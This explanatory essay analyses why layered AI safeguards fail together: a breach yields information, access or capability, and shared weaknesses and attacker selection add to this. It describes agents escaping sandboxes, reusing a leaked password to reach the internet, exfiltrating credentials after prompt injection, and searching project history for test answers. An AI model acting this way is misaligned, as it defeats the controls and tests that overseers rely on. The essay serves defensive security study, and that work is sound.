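# When breaching one AI safeguard helps an attacker past the next

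## What are layered safeguards, and what can a breach yield?

Developers usually protect an AI system with several safeguards in a row, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them to do harm. This works less well when defeating one safeguard gives the attacker something that helps defeat the next.

A company is testing an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use software tools on its own. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything else. The sandbox's one opening is to a shared service inside the company, where programs fetch the software they need. A network barrier beyond that service blocks all internet traffic that doesn't carry the right password. While looking for a quicker way to finish its task, the agent finds a flaw in the shared service and takes control of it. An engineer had left a password in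 the service's settings, and the network barrier accepts it, which gives the agent access to the internet.

A tester could have attacked the network barrier from outside for a month without getting in, and would have correctly reported that it was strong. The agent got through because it had the password, which it had only because it had first broken into the shared service. If the engineer had kept the password somewhere else, the same break-in would not have helped the agent get past the barrier.

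Each safeguard in such a series is a layer, and an attacker who gets past a layer or takes control of it has made a breach. Defence in depth means protecting something with several layers so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, describes it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across an organisation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) adopts the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The regulator's full definition also requires the layers to be independent of each other. The company in the invented case would meet NIST's definition but not the regulator's. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, likewise listed independence among the security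 lessons in its report on a July 2026 incident in which its own agents got past controls isolating them from the internet.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth, which layers several safety techniques, with a "unitary model", which looks for one extremely dependable technique, and argues that no known technique is dependable enough. Layering several techniques, each meant to be sufficient alone, can make failure much less likely, but people seldom ask how much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and notes that the usual calculation, which multiplies the layers' miss rates together, assumes that they fail independently.

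### The Swiss cheese picture

Most people who think about layered safeguards picture a model from accident research. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Every slice has holes. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first version to a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, on which the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes.

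Reason wrote that the holes in the Swiss cheese model are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", as staff tire, alarms break and procedures go stale. They don't move because something has just come through the slice in front. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, described the holes as opening and closing at random, and observed that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That suits a hospital, where a wrong prescription that gets past the doctor can't adapt to the pharmacist's check. But an attacker can study the pharmacist and take the doctor's keys on the way through, so piercing the first slice can open a hole in the second.

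Accident researchers criticised the Swiss cheese model long before anyone applied it to AI. Larouzee and Le Coze report that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected to its assumption that the barriers are independent, and that Sidney Dekker thought it encouraged a static view in which people check each component and neglect the system as a whole. Larouzee and Le Coze still defend the model. Reason said he never intended it as a scientific model that an experiment could refute, and its value lies in giving people from different professions something to discuss together. This seems a fair defence of the model as a teaching aid, but it doesn't justify using the model to estimate a failure rate.

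One of Reason's examples, Chernobyl, is closer to the attacker's case than his picture is. The operators there switched off successive safety systems before the explosion, which they could do because they already had access to the controls. Someone who steals an administrator's account is in much the same position.

An accident can also disable several layers at once without any of them helping the next to fail. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. According to Ee and colleagues, that bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, and a single low-voltage switch held. The same accident defeated all three failed mechanisms, and none failed because another had. The agent with the password, by contrast, had to get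 past the first safeguard to obtain what got it past the second. Both kinds of failure make the simple calculation wrong, but they need different repairs, and they are easy to confuse when all anyone can see is a row of failed safeguards.

### The layers around an AI system

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes a common mistake in counting layers of safeguards. Practitioners write firmer instructions for a model, train it against known attacks, and count each improvement as another layer. All of these change the same model, so the result is still a single layer, though one that lets fewer attacks through. The paper also warns against using a model to guard itself, because whatever deceives the model when it does a task may also deceive it when it checks for attacks.

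Counted in that stricter way, a well-protected AI system has perhaps eight kinds of layer, though few systems have them all.

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which developers teach the model to decline harmful requests and to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document that the model reads. This training changes what the model tends to do but cannot guarantee what it will do. *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, of which protections had held and which had broken, reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark. Attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went.

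Input and output filters, often smaller models, read what goes into and comes out of the main model and block what looks dangerous. The company also monitors accounts for patterns of misuse across many conversations and closes the accounts responsible. Someone who splits a harmful project into twenty harmless-looking questions may get each one past the filters but still be detected by this monitoring.

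Once a model can take actions as well as produce text, the controls on its environment matter more. The sandbox limits which files and programs the agent can use. Network rules restrict which other computers it can reach, usually to a list of approved addresses. Credentials (passwords, tokens and keys that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission) determine what it may do on those computers. For example, a narrow credential might let an agent read a database but not change it.

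Developers also guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model, with encryption, restricted access and limits on copying, since anyone who has the weights can run the model. The last safeguard is human response, in which people approve risky actions, look into alarms, and shut things down. But people wear out, and Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

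Attackers can encounter these layers in different orders and may never encounter some of them. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to write something forbidden doesn't need to escape the sandbox, and an attacker who wants the model's weights may go through an employee's laptop without ever prompting the model. The order matters because it determines what the attacker has already gained when they reach each layer.

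### What a breach can yield

The gains come in three kinds: information, access and capability.

A breach can yield information about how the next layer works. Many companies give a chatbot a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users are not meant to see. An attacker who talks the model into revealing it may learn which topics the operator has forbidden and which tools the model can call, and can plan the next attempt accordingly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the system prompt as readable and recommends keeping anything critical out of it. This information doesn't get an attacker past the next layer by itself, but it reduces the guessing needed. That matters most when the attacker can't make many attempts, for instance because account monitoring would catch somebody who needed a hundred but miss somebody who needed two.

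Access means a credential, or a position in the network from which the next layer is easier to reach. Anthropic describes an exercise from February 2026 in which one of its own researchers, playing the attacker, emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. Along with ordinary steps, the prompt contained instructions for the coding agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them outside, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 trials. By getting past the employee's judgement and the model's training, the researcher obtained credentials for a system that neither safeguard protected. An attacker with those credentials would not need to find a flaw in the cloud service, because the service would treat the attacker as the employee.

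A position in a network can be as useful to an attacker as a key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which explains the same coding agent's sandbox, says that file limits and network limits are each of little use without the other. If an agent under an attacker's control can reach the open network, it can send out any secret files it can read. If it can alter files outside its own area, it can escape the sandbox and gain network access that way. Breaking either limit therefore gives the attacker a way to defeat the other or exploit what it protects, even if each would do well in a separate test.

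Capability is anything that makes the attacker stronger in general, such as computing power, tools, or, in the extreme case, a model without its safeguards. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on private machines, where no filter checks the requests and no company monitors the account, and can retrain it until it stops refusing. Unlike a stolen password, which works on only one safeguard, a capable model can then help the attacker get past the remaining layers around this system or any other, including ones the attacker hasn't encountered yet.

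Real intrusions mix the three. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation of the 2026 incident at OpenAI, reports that the agents mapped an internal computing cluster, labelled credentials and server resources "LOOT", and turned the victim's machines into infrastructure they could reuse.

### Gains that last, and gains that travel

Repairing the flaw that allowed a breach closes the way in, but the attacker keeps whatever they have already copied or learned. A copied password works until somebody changes it. Knowledge of how a filter behaves stays useful until somebody rebuilds the filter, which takes longer, and copied model weights stay usable indefinitely.

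AI agents give attackers another way to keep their gains, similar to the old technique of leaving behind a program that restarts with the machine. Many agents keep notes, project files or a memory from one session to the next. Anthropic warns that if an injected instruction gets into one of these, the agent reloads it at every start. An operator might block the malicious web page and end the session, yet the agent would start the next morning with the attacker's instruction still in place.

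An attacker who breaches one safeguard can also pass the access to someone else. In network crime, some groups specialise in breaking in and sell the access to others, who do the damage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review of intrusions, reports that the median time between first access and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial break-in, which leaves almost no gap between the two. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, though this was up from 4% in 2022. In those cases, defenders typically have 22 seconds to notice the first breach and tighten the next layer before the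 second group has access. The first breach may not look alarming either, since the groups that sell access tend to use low-impact methods such as malicious advertisements.

Something similar can happen between AI agents. A main agent may send a helper to read untrusted web pages and report back. If the main agent trusts the report more than the pages because it came from its own helper, an attacker who takes over the helper gains that extra trust. Anthropic lists this among the problems it expects to grow.

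### Who the attacker may be

Anthropic sorts the risks to its agents into three sources: users who misuse a model, outsiders who attack through it, and models that do harm nobody asked for. These categories also apply to other systems. A US government request for information about the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) lists similar risks, including models with deliberately planted backdoors and attacks through hostile data. It separately lists models that pursue the wrong objective even though no one has tampered with them.

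Attackers start with different levels of access. A person misusing a chatbot has an account and has to get past refusal training, filters and account monitoring more or less directly. An outsider who hides instructions in a document may have no account at all. But if the injection works, this first breach supplies nearly all of the outsider's access. They act with the permissions of the user whose agent read the document, which can include the user's files, email and credentials.

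An AI agent acting beyond its task starts with more access than either, because its developers have already placed it inside the sandbox and given it computing power, tools and often a working knowledge of the systems around it. Calling it an attacker describes what it does to the layers and does not imply malice. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete their assigned task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic believes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A password stored in the settings of a shared service is one such route.

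## Why can the layers' failure rates not simply be multiplied?

Suppose a tester attacks three layers separately, and each fails in 10% of attempts. That 10% is the layer's stand-alone failure rate, meaning how often it fails against an attacker who has gained nothing from an earlier breach. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a thousand, so the layers together seem to stop 99.9% of attacks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of the checks that developers place on AI agents' actions, describes this reasoning as the usual justification for stacking these checks.

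As with the network barrier in the invented company, the tester has tested the second layer only from outside. Real attackers reach it after getting past the first, so they may have found something there that they can use, and they may be more skilled than the average attacker.

A layer can have a failure rate even when attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) made this case for computer security in general in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. The attacker knows what they are doing, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack next, or how, or when, and needs probability to reason about that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that such numbers are often educated guesses, and that statistics are close to useless for a one-off attack by a hostile government. But they argued that some conclusions, such as which of two designs is better, hold over a wide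 range of guesses. Similarly, an invented failure rate of 10% is enough to show how far off the multiplication can be, but not to measure how safe a system is.

### The chain rule

Write F1 for the event that the first layer fails, and F2 and F3 for the other two. The chance that all three fail is

P(all three fail) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F1 and F2)

where the upright bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any three events. Its second and third factors are conditional failure rates: how often a layer fails given that the layers before it have already failed. The plain product P(F1) × P(F2) × P(F3) is the special case in which the earlier failures make no difference to the later rates. Statisticians call the layers independent in that case, and only in that case.

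If the layers are independent and each fails 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first layer, 10 get past the second, and one gets past the third. This matches the 0.1% found by multiplying. But suppose breaching the first layer yields a password that raises the second layer's failure rate to 40%, and breaching both raises the third layer's to 80%. The first layer still lets 100 attacks through, but the second now lets through 40 and the third 32. The combined failure rate is 3.2%, which is 32 times the multiplied figure, even though the tester's three measurements were all correct.

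The three single rates give only a range for how often all the layers fail together. An attack that gets past all three has got past each one, so they can't fail together more often than the strongest fails by itself, which here is 10%. *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails around generative AI, proves this bound and adds that multiplying the rates requires independence, which it calls "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". The layers might also never fail on the same attack, so the joint rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the product, 0.1%, is one guess in that range. Wrongly assuming independence can produce a larger error when there are more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but one time in ten if their failures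 always coincide.

Even the upper bound, the smaller of the two layers' failure rates, can be wrong when it is calculated from stand-alone rates and a breach can yield something useful. Suppose the shared service in the invented company fails 20% of the time, the network barrier fails 1% of the time against outsiders, and the password in the service's settings always opens the barrier. Both then fail together 20% of the time, far above the 1% bound. The bound is mathematically valid, but it requires the barrier's failure rate over all attackers, including those who hold the password, which is about 21%. The 1% came from a test in which nobody held it. If only stand-alone rates are available, the only safe ceiling is the failure rate of the first layer the attacker meets.

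### Three sources of dependence

Littlewood and Strigini considered a group of servers that back each other up, such as the 13 root name servers at the top of the internet's address system, and an attacker who wants to corrupt them unnoticed. If every server has its own well-chosen password, the attacker has to do the work 13 times. If they all run software with the same back door, corrupting all 13 takes hardly more work than corrupting one. If damage to a single server can subvert the whole set, the attacker only has to corrupt one.

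Three things can make layers fail together. One is a shared weakness, a single flaw or condition that makes several layers fail, whether or not breaching one helps an attacker breach the next. Another is causal dependence, in which a later layer fails more often because of what the attacker gained by breaching an earlier one, such as a stolen password. The third is attacker selection. Attackers who pass one layer are on average more able, so they pass the next more often, even if the design has no flaw and the first breach gave them nothing they could use.

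A shared weakness can cause most joint failures even when it is rare. Suppose one attack in a hundred uses a trick that none of the three layers detects. Against the other 99, the layers fail independently at about 9.1%, which keeps each layer's overall failure rate at 10%. All three now fail on about 1.1% of attacks, and nearly all of those attacks use the trick. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness lowers the total to about 1.0%, and even twenty such layers would not bring it below 1%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protective systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, notes that when each of two barriers seldom fails independently, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures. *SAGE* concludes that, past a certain point, improving the individual layers achieves nothing and only reducing the common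 cause helps. It recommends layers from different vendors, trained on different data.

### How differences between attackers make layers fail together

Attacker selection is the least obvious of the three, and the mathematics describing it comes from research on flight software. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how much reliability an aircraft gains from running several programs written by separate teams. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

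Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input x. The teams don't talk to each other, so on that one input their programs fail independently, and two of them both fail with chance θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the useful figure is the average over all inputs, written E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another, and its definition is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Moving one term across gives

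E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The left side is the chance that both programs fail. The first term on the right is the product of their average failure rates. A variance can't be negative, so under these assumptions multiplying the rates never overstates the danger, and it is correct only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If one condition is picked at random for both coins, each shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for independent coins.

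Multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how often programs fail together when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of the traffic and never causes a failure. A typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplication predicts that two programs both fail 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. Eckhardt and Lee had warned that a low failure rate does not imply independence, which depends on how much the rate varies between inputs. In one of their hypothetical cases, a designer who assumed independence would have used five programs voting on each answer when seventeen were needed.

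The same model applies to layered safeguards, with attackers in place of inputs and layers in place of programs. Now θ is the chance that a particular attacker gets past any one layer, and it varies from attacker to attacker. Suppose that of 10,000 attackers, 9,000 are weak and have a 2% chance of passing each layer, while 1,000 are much more able and have an 82% chance. Suppose also that breaching one layer doesn't help any attacker get past another.

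At the first layer, 180 weak attackers and 820 able ones get through, for a total of 1,000 and a failure rate of 10%. The second and third layers would each have the same failure rate if all 10,000 attackers went straight to that layer. But only the 1,000 reach the second layer, and 676 of them, nearly all able, get through, so it fails in 67.6% of the cases in which the first did. The third layer lets 551 through, so 5.5% of all attackers get past all three. That is 55 times the 0.1% that multiplying the rates gives, and higher than the 3.2% in the stolen-password case.

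The equation gives the same answer for the first two layers. The average of θ is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0576, so the chance that both layers fail is 0.1² + 0.0576 = 0.0676. Dividing by the first layer's failure rate of 0.1 gives a 67.6% chance that the second fails once the first has. To explain the rise, Littlewood and colleagues say that when one program fails, an observer should suspect that "it is probably a difficult demand" and expect the other to fail as well. Here, a breach of the first layer is evidence that the attacker is able. Able attackers make up 10% of those who reach the first layer, 82% of those who reach the second and over 99% of those who reach the third.

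The example is deliberately extreme, and it assumes that an attacker who is good at breaching one layer is good at breaching all of them, which won't always be true. Someone who can talk a chatbot out of its rules may have no idea how to break out of a sandbox. If the two skills were unrelated, the attackers who got past the chatbot would be no more likely than other attackers to escape the sandbox. The effect is stronger when the layers require more similar skills.

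### Why a high conditional rate doesn't prove that a breach helped

In the crowd of 10,000, the second layer fails in two-thirds of the cases where the first did, even though no password has leaked. A defender who suspected a leak might change the passwords and isolate the first layer, but the combined failure rate would stay at 5.5%.

Economists have struggled with the same problem. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, considered two explanations for why people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. Either the experience changed them, which he called true state dependence, or they differed from other people all along, which he called spurious state dependence. He illustrated the two with urns. In one scheme, each person has an urn with a different mix of red and black balls and puts each ball back after drawing it.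 In the other, all urns start out the same, but anyone who draws a red ball gets extra red balls added to their urn. In both schemes, people who have drawn red are more likely to draw red again, but drawing red changes a person's chance of drawing it again only in the second. Heckman traced the problem back to research on accident proneness in the 1940s and 1950s, when statisticians tried and failed to distinguish the two explanations using counts of each person's accidents.

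His own data, on the employment of married women, suggested that both explanations were partly right. For women past their childbearing years, having worked before made later work more likely. But methods that did not properly account for differences between the women greatly exaggerated this effect. Someone who infers causal dependence directly from a list of intrusions is likely to overstate it too.

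Shared weaknesses make joint failure rates even harder to interpret. Yang found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions both missed 5.2%, where multiplication predicts 1.1%. Each judge also missed about half of what the other missed. Neither judge's failure could have helped an attacker past the other, because both judged the same prepared actions and no attacker was adapting to them. Yang couldn't determine how much of the link between their failures came from some actions being harder to judge. Estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how the study measured difficulty and what it counted as a miss.

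Heckman dealt with this problem by following the same people for years. Defenders seldom have such a record because attackers don't identify themselves. But a tester, unlike an economist studying employment, can assign the experience at random. The tester takes attackers who have not breached the first layer, gives a random half of them whatever a breach would have yielded, such as the password, and sends everyone to the second layer. The two halves are equally able on average and face the same layer with the same flaws, so if the half with the password gets through more often, the password is the reason.

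For the invented figures, the results would be as follows. The first layer fails 10% of the time in every row.

| What links the layers | Second fails, given that the first did | Third fails, given that the first two did | All three fail | Second fails when attackers get the gain at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independence) | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Shared weakness | 18.2% | 59.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
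| Attacker selection | 67.6% | 81.6% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Causal dependence | 40% | 80% | 3.2% | 40% |

Only the last column isolates causal dependence. The second layer's conditional failure rate is highest in the case where breaching the first layer did not help the attacker.

The choice of attackers for such a test matters because some gains help only those with the skill to use them. Anyone can use a password, but a map of the internal network might raise able attackers' chance of breaching the second layer from 82% to 100% and leave weak attackers' chance at 2%. If the map were given to attackers picked at random from the whole pool, the second layer's failure rate would rise only from 10% to 11.8%, and a tester might dismiss the effect. Among attackers who get past the first layer, most of whom are able, the map would raise the rate from 67.6% to 82.4%. A fairer test would therefore use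 people who can breach the first layer and withhold the gain from a random half of them. Assumed-breach tests, which start the attacker with the gains of an earlier breach, use the same principle.

### What "independent" leaves out

Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers had over-used the word "independent". In the early literature on software reliability, independent teams wrote independent versions in the hope that these would fail independently. Only independent failure has a formal definition, and neither independent teams nor independent versions guarantee it. Littlewood and Strigini judged it hard to justify, and "rarely (if ever) correct", to claim that two versions that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million.

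They found a different mistake in security research. One paper they quote treats two methods as independent if "compromising A provides no information that makes it easier to compromise B", and vice versa. This definition describes layers without causal dependence well, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates, because other factors can still make both methods fail together. The crowd of 10,000 attackers meets the definition, since nobody learned anything from any breach, yet multiplying the rates still gave a result that was off by a factor of 55.

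Their own equation has the opposite gap, because it leaves out causal dependence. For two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack, they wrote the chance that both miss the next attack as the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is high when the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. This equation assumes that the detectors fail independently on any specific attack. That is reasonable for detectors running on separate machines and watching the same traffic, but not for the agent that found a password in the shared service. Even with the agent and its methods held fixed, the barrier's chance of failing depended on whether the service had already been breached. Causal dependence therefore has to be included through the chain rule, with a separate estimate of each layer's chance of failing once the attacker has what it gained from the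 earlier layers.

### When dependence works in the defender's favour

Dependence can also be negative, meaning the layers fail together less often than multiplication predicts. If the first breach sets off an alarm and the operators tighten the second layer, the second layer's failure rate might drop from 10% to 2%, and the two would fail together on 0.2% of attacks instead of 1%.

Negative dependence can arise without any alarm if the layers have different blind spots. Eckhardt and Lee's result doesn't rule this out, because they drew all their programs from the same population. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which the two teams must use different methods and so find different inputs difficult. The variance in the equation then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack. One detector misses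 1% of the first type and 19% of the second, and the other detector does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall. If they fail independently within each type, only 0.19% of attacks get past both, compared with the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Measuring by type also tightens the upper bound on how often both layers miss. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a designer can take the smaller of the two miss rates within each type and average those. In this example that gives an upper bound of 1%, however closely the failures are linked within a type, compared with 10% from the overall rates. They criticised published evaluations of detectors for mostly reporting a single average, which leaves out the information a designer needs to choose a good pair. They also recommended making each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. Still, few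 designers could safely count on a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could yet justify assuming one in a real system, and attackers choose which types of attack to send.

Testing layers one at a time can also make a stack look worse than it is. Attackers who adapt will use a different method on each layer, and a method that defeats one may be useless against the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the example of a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. A prompt must be fluent to pass it, but fluency doesn't help against a classifier that judges what the prompt means. Two layers can therefore each have a high failure rate even though very few prompts get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that a layer may alter a prompt before passing it on, so the next layer receives a different input from the one it was tested on.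 They conclude that separate test results do not predict whether the assembled stack will do better or worse than those results imply.

### The multiplication applied to generative AI

People who design AI safeguards know most of this and often multiply anyway. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, multiplies the estimated chances of getting past four of its layers. It then questions the result, because three of the layers rely on interpreting a conversation's meaning and the same attack may evade all three. It corrects for this with a formula that has an adjustable setting and gives a rate between the plain product and the rate of a single layer. For three layers that each fail 10% of the time, the halfway setting gives 1%, compared with 0.1% from plain multiplication. The formula is useful for checking how much the answer depends on assuming the layers fail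 independently, but somebody has to choose the setting, and the formula doesn't distinguish a shared weakness from a stolen password.

The fullest treatment is a section on "the arithmetic of independence" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026. Its example is an invented insurance company's AI assistant. The section gives each safeguard a made-up chance of stopping each kind of attack, then adds the safeguards one by one. For a direct injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input filter catches 70% of attacks and an output filter catches 50%. The attack succeeds 40% of the time against the model alone and 6% of the time against all three safeguards.

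An indirect injection, hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves, does much better. It succeeds 80% of the time against the model alone and 76% once the input filter is added, because retrieved documents don't pass through that filter. The output filter lowers the rate to 42%. It falls to 4.2% only when the company splits the assistant into two models. One reads untrusted documents but has no permissions, and it passes a summary to the other, which has the permissions but never receives the documents. An attempt to retrieve files that the user has no right to see gets past the model and both filters every time. Only access control on the documents themselves lowers its success rate, to 2%. The two filters also wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

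The book's simulation of 2,000 requests of each kind agrees with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. This confirms the algebra but can't test the assumption of independence, because both calculations rely on it.

The book describes three ways the assumption that layers fail independently can break down. The first two are shared weaknesses. Safeguards built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same input, and safeguards that can't process the same language miss the same attacks, so an Indian company can't rely on miss rates measured in English. The third is causal dependence. If the assistant is split into a model that reads documents and a model that has the permissions, an attacker who takes over the first can use the summary it writes to get an instruction to the second, and the split no longer protects anything.

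If the output filter came from the same family as the assistant's model and missed every direct injection that fooled the model, the attack would succeed 12% of the time instead of 6.0%. If the input filter shared the flaw as well, the rate would be back at 40%. The book's list omits attacker selection. In its calculation, everyone who tries a direct injection is equally likely to get past a given safeguard. If the same people tend to be good at fooling all three, 6.0% would be too low even with safeguards from three different vendors.

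Multiplication is still the right place to start, according to the paper, because it shows which attacks face only one safeguard and which face none. That seems right, and the most useful figures for this purpose depend least on the safeguards failing independently. Only one safeguard stops any unauthorised retrieval, so the 2% figure for that attack involves almost no multiplying. It is as reliable as the estimate for that safeguard, at least until an attacker uses the login of somebody who is allowed to read the files. The 4.2% figure for indirect injection is the product of four safeguards' miss rates, and a dependence between any two of them could make it too low.

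## How often do separate safeguards fail together?

Engineers were measuring shared weaknesses long before chatbots had filters. In the late 1970s, software researchers proposed having separately written versions of a program vote on each answer, a method that Eckhardt and Lee later analysed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently.

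Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran it on a million random inputs. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%.

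Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post, independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Some pairs failed together much more often than that tenfold excess suggests. One Californian program failed on only 97 of the million inputs, and a particular Virginian program also failed on 94 of those. That is a failure rate of 97%, compared with the Virginian program's overall rate of 0.23%.

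The two programs failed because they shared a weakness, not because one failure caused the other. Nothing had passed between them, so repairing the Californian program would not have stopped the Virginian one from failing.

The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, which is the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model.

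### The objections, and a repeat with AI agents

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the voting technique, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as blaming a "casual programming process", inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow much variety. The critics also said their own experiments had produced different results.

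Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no sign that the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics' specification ran to 64 pages because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to write different programs. The most persuasive part of the reply is that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, repeated the analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson conceded some force to the objection that all of these experiments used students.

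In one experiment, groups of three programs that voted on each answer failed on 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been roughly 0.0001%.

A better development process might produce programs that do fail independently, but Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming this at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need. The usual limit for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

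In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

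Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers had the same problem with pumps and emergency generators, and they needed a number for it. The simplest way to get one is the beta-factor method, which process plants also use. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that strike all copies at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of two copies fails with probability p, then

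P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose each copy of a safeguard fails 1% of the time (p), and 5% of those failures (β) have a common cause that makes every copy fail. Two copies then fail together from a common cause 0.05% of the time and from separate causes about 0.009% of the time. The total is 0.059%, compared with 0.01% if the copies were independent, and common causes account for about 85% of it. Adding a third copy lowers the total only to 0.050%.

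For equipment with a long history, analysts estimate β from failure records as roughly the share of failures that were part of an event affecting several copies. If there are too few records, they score the design against a checklist, which covers, for example, whether the copies are in separate rooms, use different technology and have different maintenance crews. Typical values of β range from about 1% to 10%.

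AI safeguards can fall far outside that range. In Yang's study, the overlap between the actions the two AI judges missed corresponds to a β of about 47%.

Even a good estimate of β from accident records would be a poor guide to deliberate attack, because accidents hit the common weakness only by chance, while an attacker looks for it. If two filters both fail on text in a certain language, that flaw might account for one in twenty failures among ordinary users, but an attacker who knows about it will write in that language every time. For that attacker β is close to 100%, and if the trick is published it rises for everyone else too. Alotaibi and Ahmed, summarising earlier research, describe the adversary as the common cause in security, and note that an attacker who targets a property shared by several classifiers can defeat them all with the effort of defeating one.

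The method also does not account for causal dependence, because it assumes that one event disables both copies. If an intruder takes a password from one layer and uses it on another a week later, an analyst may record two unrelated failures. The analyst may also treat them as a common cause and recommend more varied equipment, which would not stop the intruder from reusing the password.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

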